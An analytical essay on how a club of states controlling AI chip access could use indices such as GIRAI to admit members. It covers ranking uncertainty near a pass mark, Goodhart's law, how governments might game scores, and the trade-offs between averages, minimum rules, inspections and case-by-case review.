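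Four cases cannot establish that these features caused the responses. The systems differ in subject, period, stakes and design, and there is no group of similar systems without consequences to compare them with. The cases are also well documented, which favours large institutions and scandals. The World Bank's irregularities are public because its own employees reported them, more than two and a half years after the change to China's score. Outside readers of the ranking could not have detected that change from the published figures.

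## Choosing a pass mark, and how states could game it

World Bank staff moved China seven places in the Doing Business ranking by changing its score by less than one point. Scores would also bunch together in any ranking that a club used for admission. Countries near the pass mark, the score or rank needed to get in, could therefore pass or fail because of the publisher's method, even if no government tried to influence its score. Once governments knew the mark, some would look for the easiest way to reach it.

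### A pass mark at rank 40

Auditors recomputed GIRAI's ranking in 47 ways to test how much it depends on the method. According to Adeleke and colleagues, 42 of these combine one of seven ways of rescaling the indicators, one of three sets of weights, and either an ordinary or a geometric average of the pillar scores. The other five compare countries by their positions and ignore the size of the gaps between them.

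Adeleke and colleagues report results from the 15 models closest to GIRAI's own. These use ordinary averages and linear rescaling, which preserves the relative distances between countries on each indicator. A country's rank interval is the range of its ranks after the highest and lowest are dropped. Across these linear models, 32.6% of countries moved five places or fewer and 65.2% moved ten or fewer. The other 47 countries moved more than ten.

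Suppose a club admitted the top 40.

| Country | Published rank | Rank interval | Result at rank 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 37 | 37–44 | pass |
| Singapore | 40 | 38–51 | pass |
| Israel | 41 | 28–52 | fail |
| China | 42 | 40–72 | fail |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 | fail |

Another defensible method would reverse the result for each of these five countries. Altogether, 14 countries have intervals that cross the pass mark. Seven of them pass on the published ranking, including Croatia and Hungary, which apply the same EU rules to frontier developers as Italy, ranked 2nd. The other seven fail, including India, Viet Nam and Egypt. Of the remaining countries, 33 pass across their whole interval and 88 fail across theirs.

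A different pass mark would change which countries have grounds to complain. Only five countries' intervals cross rank 25, but they include those of the United States (21–33) and Canada (18–26). GIRAI's ranks are most stable at the top and bottom, where a club is least likely to set its pass mark.

Summary statistics can hide this problem. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, tested an extreme change of weights. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the original, but ten jurisdictions moved to a different tier.

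A pass mark set by rank also makes governments compete for a fixed number of places. If five governments below South Korea published broad AI strategies and overtook it, South Korea would drop from 37th to 42nd and lose its place even though its own rules had not changed. A fixed score avoids this, but the club would have to justify the number, and each change in the publisher's method would alter what the number meant.

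### What the intervals leave out

GIRAI's rank intervals understate the uncertainty because they leave out the models that moved ranks most, especially those that combine geometric averages with equal pillar weights. Leaving them out is reasonable for a general index of responsible AI, which intentionally lets strengths offset weaknesses. But a club that did not let strong institutions make up for a missing safety law would be choosing one of the excluded methods.

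All 47 models also use the same coded evidence. The reviewers who check it see the country researcher's answers, so their approval doesn't show what a second researcher working alone would have recorded. One coding decision can matter near the pass mark. New Zealand ranks 39th with 45.8 points and has no recorded case of government misuse of AI. Recording one case would cut its score to 44.0, less than half a point above China in 42nd place.

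Missing data also add some uncertainty. When the auditors recomputed the ranking without estimates for missing values, Hong Kong (43rd) and Ukraine (44th) each moved at least four places.

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes in weights could reorder countries in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which ranked 62 countries on seven measures of AI capacity. Raising the weight on infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowering the weight on the operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05 made Canada and South Korea swap 5th and 6th place.

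Campello and colleagues then drew thousands of random sets of weights and ranked each pair of countries by which scored higher more often. The United States and China stayed first and second, but the United Kingdom fell from 4th to 7th. About 30% of country pairs changed order. When the random weights had to follow Tortoise's order of importance, the United Kingdom kept 4th place, so its rank depends on a judgement about what matters most but not on the exact weights.

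A club could use this technique to publish the probability that a country passes, and treat a country that passes with 55% of reasonable sets of weights differently from one that passes with 99%. It would still have to decide which sets of weights were reasonable.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, also lists them, and each could affect a club.

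- *Regressional*: the score is an imperfect guide to stringency, so the countries with the highest scores include some that were lucky. If scores and stringency have a correlation of 0.8, countries two standard deviations above average on the score will be only 1.6 above average in stringency. Nobody needs to cheat for this to happen.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. A government with five AI policies may regulate more strictly than one with none, but one with fifty may simply publish a lot.
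- *Causal*: both the score and stringency reflect something else, such as a capable civil service. Raising the score directly then does nothing for stringency.
- *Adversarial*: governments know the formula and work on it deliberately.

Gaming a measure can waste effort or do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing a measure further does nothing for the real goal, and "strong" when it damages the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that this gap is independent of the goal. They find that dependence doesn't change the result when extreme values are rare in both the gap and the goal.

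For a club that admits states by score, extreme gaps between score and actual regulation would come from a few states that could earn excellent scores with almost no regulation. Admitting the highest scorers would then favour those states.

### How much weight to put on a score

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a decision-maker who sees one number for each applicant. Applicants can inflate the number, some more easily than others, and inflate it more when the decision depends on it more. In a club's terms:

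*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *x* is a country's score, *η* is the score its rules would earn if nothing depended on the result, *γ* is the government's skill at gaming, and *m* is how easily anyone can manipulate the score. The club chooses *β*, which is how much better it treats a country for each extra point. The club wants the treatment to match *η*.

If gaming skill is unrelated to stringency, the club's average squared error, as a share of the variation in *η*, is (1 − *β*)² + *kβ*⁴. The constant *k* is larger when scores are easier to manipulate or governments differ more in gaming skill. The table uses *k* = 0.875, which reproduces an example in the paper.

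| How the club uses the score | *β* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ignores it | 0 | 1.00 |
| uses it cautiously | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| keeps re-estimating until the rule fits the data | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| takes it at face value | 1 | 0.88 |

Taking the score at face value is hardly better than ignoring it, because the club's reliance on the score makes governments inflate it. A club that kept adjusting its rule to fit the latest data would settle on a weight of 0.7 for the score. Frankel and Kartik prove that it would do better by committing to a lower weight. The commitment is hard to keep because governments game the score less at a weight of 0.6, and the data then seem to justify a weight of about 0.75.

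This result is a reason against using a pass mark. With a pass mark, an extra point affects a country's access only if it lifts the country over the mark, so governments just below it have the strongest reason to game their scores. Access that rose gradually with the score would weaken that incentive.

But the model treats all manipulation as useless, and a club also wants governments to respond by tightening their rules. Making the reward less sensitive to the score would weaken the incentive for real reform as well as for gaming.

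### The measured task and the vital one

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure results. They mention the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

Their formal example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful the work is, and a careless job is worthless. The builder takes some satisfaction in the work and will put in a certain number of hours without a bonus. The builder doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so will follow the owner's wishes. But any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care. The builder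 then puts all the effort into speed, so the best bonus is zero.

Suppose a government that wants to join a club has ten specialists who can either draft rules or inspect developers, and the value of its regime is the number of drafters multiplied by the number of inspectors. Five of each gives a value of 25. If the club admits countries based only on the text of their laws, the government has a reason to put all ten on drafting, which gives a value of zero.

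This result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the government would do some regulating anyway. A state with its own reasons to worry about frontier AI resembles the builder, but a state that only wants chips would not regulate unless its access to them depended on it.

Drafting laws and inspecting also compete for staff, money and ministers' attention, particularly in a small administration. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two tasks make each other easier, it becomes more attractive to reward the measured one. Law and enforcement do support each other to some extent, since a regulator usually needs a statute before it can demand documents or impose a fine.

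Evidence from education suggests that governments shift effort towards what outsiders measure. In *The Millennium Development Goals and Education*, Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues (2019) studied school enrolment in 114 countries after the United Nations set development targets in 2000 that covered primary but not secondary schooling. Governments shifted effort from secondary to primary schooling, and the shift was largest in opaque and undemocratic states.

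In a club, governments may therefore distort their efforts most where outsiders find it hardest to check. Accountable governments diverted less effort but also responded less to the target itself. The comparison is imperfect because children who finish primary school can go on to secondary school, so some of the shift may have been worthwhile. Bisbee and colleagues leave open whether the shift made people better off.

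### Buying the cheapest points

Suppose a club scores each country from 0 to 100 on the text of its law, the capacity of its regulator and its enforcement record. The pass mark is 50. A state that wants access to chips starts with 25 for text, 50 for capacity and 25 for enforcement. Each extra point takes 1 unit of money and political effort for text, 4 for capacity and 10 for enforcement.

| Rule for combining the scores | Cheapest way to reach 50 | Cost | Final text, capacity and enforcement |
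|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 points of text | 50 | 75, 50, 25 |
| Geometric mean | 75 points of text | 75 | 100, 50, 25 |
| Minimum | 25 points each of text and enforcement | 275 | 50, 50, 50 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Here the cube root of 100 × 50 × 25 is 50, so the state can still pass on the text of its laws alone. Only the minimum rule, which counts a state's lowest score, makes it fund enforcement.

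GIRAI's auditors used a milder geometric mean, which adds 50 to each pillar score before multiplying and subtracts 50 afterwards, so that a zero on one pillar doesn't make the total zero. With this version, the state's final scores of 100, 50 and 25 would give 54, and it could pass with less text.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about averages by studying rankings of AI models. A developer can often change a model's place in a ranking based on an arithmetic mean by training it on a few of the test tasks. The developer would have to train on many more tasks if models were ranked by how often they beat each rival, task by task. The analysis assumes that training on a task brings a perfect score, which makes cheating look easier than it usually is.

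### What each rule costs honest states

Rules that are harder to game also reject more states that deserve to pass. Consider two honest applicants with uneven records.

| Applicant | Text | Capacity | Enforcement | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong new law, no cases yet | 90 | 80 | 0 | 57, pass | 0, fail | 0, fail |
| Light statute, active regulator | 20 | 80 | 80 | 60, pass | 50.4, pass | 20, fail |

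South Korea could resemble the first applicant, because its government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Both fail under the minimum rule.

*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) shows how much the choice of method can change the rank of a country with uneven scores. It ranks ten countries on sustainable wellbeing under more than ten methods. One country with a high income and almost no environmental achievement came first when a statistical procedure set the weights. The same country came last or nearly last under most methods that limit how far a high score in one area can offset a low score in another, and a method with a veto excluded it. Countries with balanced records moved by two places or fewer.

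Measurement error also hurts applicants with balanced scores. Suppose a qualified state's true score is 60 on all three parts and a lax state's is 40, and each published part score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The last column repeats the effort a state needs to pass if it goes after the points that are easiest to gain.

| Rule | Qualified state wrongly excluded | Lax state wrongly admitted | Cost to the buying state |
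|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 50 | 4% | 4% | 50 |
| Geometric mean of at least 50 | 5% | 3% | 75 |
| Every part at least 50 | 40% | 0.4% | 275 |
| Every part at least 40 | 7% | 13% | 165 |
| Every part at least 40 and average of at least 50 | 9% | 3% | 185 |

Under the strict minimum rule, one unlucky error is enough to exclude a state. With six parts instead of three, the rule would exclude a qualified state nearly two-thirds of the time. In this example, combining lower floors with a pass mark for the average works much better. Compared with the plain average, this combination more than triples the buying state's cost and raises wrongful exclusions from 4% to 9%.

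*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) makes a related recommendation for rating scientists, that high scores should offset low ones within one kind of resource but not across different ways of failing. A club could apply this by averaging several features of the legal text, since the same drafting effort produces them all, and setting separate minimum scores for the law, the regulator and enforcement.

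The example depends on enforcement being expensive to fake. If the state could earn enforcement points for 2 units each by holding workshops or staging inspections, the cost of passing under the combined rule would fall from 185 units to 65.

### Designs that make gaming harder

A list of required provisions would leave states much less room to substitute easy points for harder ones. A club might require a duty to report serious incidents, an assessment before release and a regulator with the power to halt a model. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers often use constraints instead of rewards when they can't measure performance well. Required provisions are a similar constraint, because a state gains nothing by publishing more strategy documents.

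A list of required provisions can exclude states that reach the same result by other means, and it has to stay short while frontier AI laws are so incomplete. Of the nine jurisdictions scored in the trial, only the EU had something under all six provisions, and only because the trial counted its code of practice.

Evidence of enforcement is harder to fabricate than legal text, but a club would have to choose carefully which evidence to use. Counting cases would reward regulators for opening trivial ones and penalise a country whose three developers all complied. Reviewers could instead ask the regulator to show who read one developer's latest safety report, what they asked, and what changed as a result. This would test whether the regulator does its work, even if it has never imposed a fine. Developers would object to sharing confidential material with foreign officials, so a club would need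 rules on who could see it.

Unannounced checks make gaming riskier because governments don't know what to prepare. Frankel and Kartik cite work on random decisions and randomised rewards as ways to reduce manipulation. Suppose a club has 30 requirements and, after each government declares that it meets them all, draws five at random for detailed inspection. A government that met only 20 would escape detection about 11% of the time.

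The penalty must also be large enough to deter cheating. If the club examines a fifth of its members each year, the harm to a government from losing membership must be at least five times its yearly gain from cheating. Foreign inspectors need permission to visit a ministry, so the surprise would probably be which files they ask to see.

A club could also base its first scores on evidence from before anyone knew what depended on them. Governments had no reason to game GIRAI's current edition for a club's sake, because no such club existed when its evidence period ended in September 2025. A purpose-built score could likewise use only laws and records from before the club was announced. This works only once, and it penalises governments that regulate later. New York's duties, for example, begin in January 2027. A club could let such jurisdictions apply for individual review, but their new laws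 might then be partly a response to the reward.

If an outside publisher set the scores, club members could not change an ally's score, as the history of Doing Business suggests they might want to. The people who collect the evidence could still come under pressure. GIRAI relies on researchers working in the countries they assess, and a researcher in a repressive state would be in a difficult position if a low score could end the government's access to chips. An outside publisher may also refuse the role, change its method or run out of money.

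Separate marks for entry and expulsion would reduce arbitrary changes of membership. Suppose a member's true score is 52 and the error in its published score has a standard deviation of 3. With a single mark at 50, its published score would fall below the mark about 25% of the time. If the club expelled members only below 45, the score would fall that low about 1% of the time. But a member could then relax its rules a little without losing its place.

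Reviewing each jurisdiction individually is practical because so few host frontier developers or could attract them. Reviewers could read a country's law, question its regulator and write a reasoned decision. A government could still mislead them, but it couldn't pass by collecting points in areas unrelated to frontier safety. The weakness of review is that reviewers would have discretion and might be lenient with allies and harsh with rivals. Published reasons, fixed questions and a right of appeal would help outsiders notice this bias but wouldn't prevent it.

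### Four positions on using a score

People could reasonably disagree about how much a score should decide, and some would let it decide admission. The best argument for this is that discretionary decisions have errors too, and nobody publishes their size. A fixed mark applies equally to small states and powerful allies, shows an excluded government what it must change, and lets anyone check the result. A minister who wanted to admit a friendly country with weak rules would have to change the formula in public.

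This argument depends on a score that measures the stringency of rules for frontier AI, which the general indices don't measure. If the club used GIRAI, it would apply its rule impartially but to the wrong quantity. A score built for this purpose, with a minimum for each part, would be a better test for membership, but it would still misclassify some states near the pass mark, and governments would study it closely for ways to game it.

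Others would use a score only as a first screen and leave the hard cases to reviewers. If a hundred governments applied, the club could not examine them all at once. It could sort them by their rank intervals, and with a pass mark at rank 40, only 14 countries would need a closer look. Mistakes would matter less, provided the screen set the order of review and never refused anyone by itself.

GIRAI would be a poor screen for this purpose. It would pass the United States and the Kyrgyz Republic without review, because their rank intervals lie entirely within the top 40. But American federal law places no binding safety duties on frontier developers, and the Kyrgyz code covers automated decisions and risk assessments for AI systems in general. The United Arab Emirates, which has the capital to attract a developer, would fail without review because its rank interval is 55–69. Asking first whether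 a country hosts frontier developers, or could soon do so, would be a more relevant screen and harder to game.

A more cautious option is to use published scores only as background. Reviewers would use an index's archive of laws to find documents, and would re-examine a country if its score dropped sharply or contradicted their own assessment. Frankel and Kartik's result supports this use, because governments have less reason to manipulate a number that has little effect on decisions. The publisher could also continue its work without becoming a gatekeeper. Keeping the scores' role small would be difficult, however, because governments competed over their Doing Business rank although it had no formal consequences, and busy officials may rely on a ready-made number more than the rules intend.

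The last position is to use no score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder example supports this in theory, since rewarding the measurable part of a task can destroy the part that matters most. It also makes sense because few countries are relevant. If reviewers must read every important statute anyway, a total score adds little except something to lobby over. A written finding that a country has no power to halt a dangerous model is more useful than a score of 47, both to the club and to the government concerned.

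Reviewers would still have to weigh one weakness against another, and without a formula, outsiders couldn't see how they did it. A rejected government might reasonably suspect political bias, especially if an ally of the leading members got in with similar gaps in its law. Even without a published score, governments would still gain from looking strict, because access to chips would depend on what the reviewers saw.
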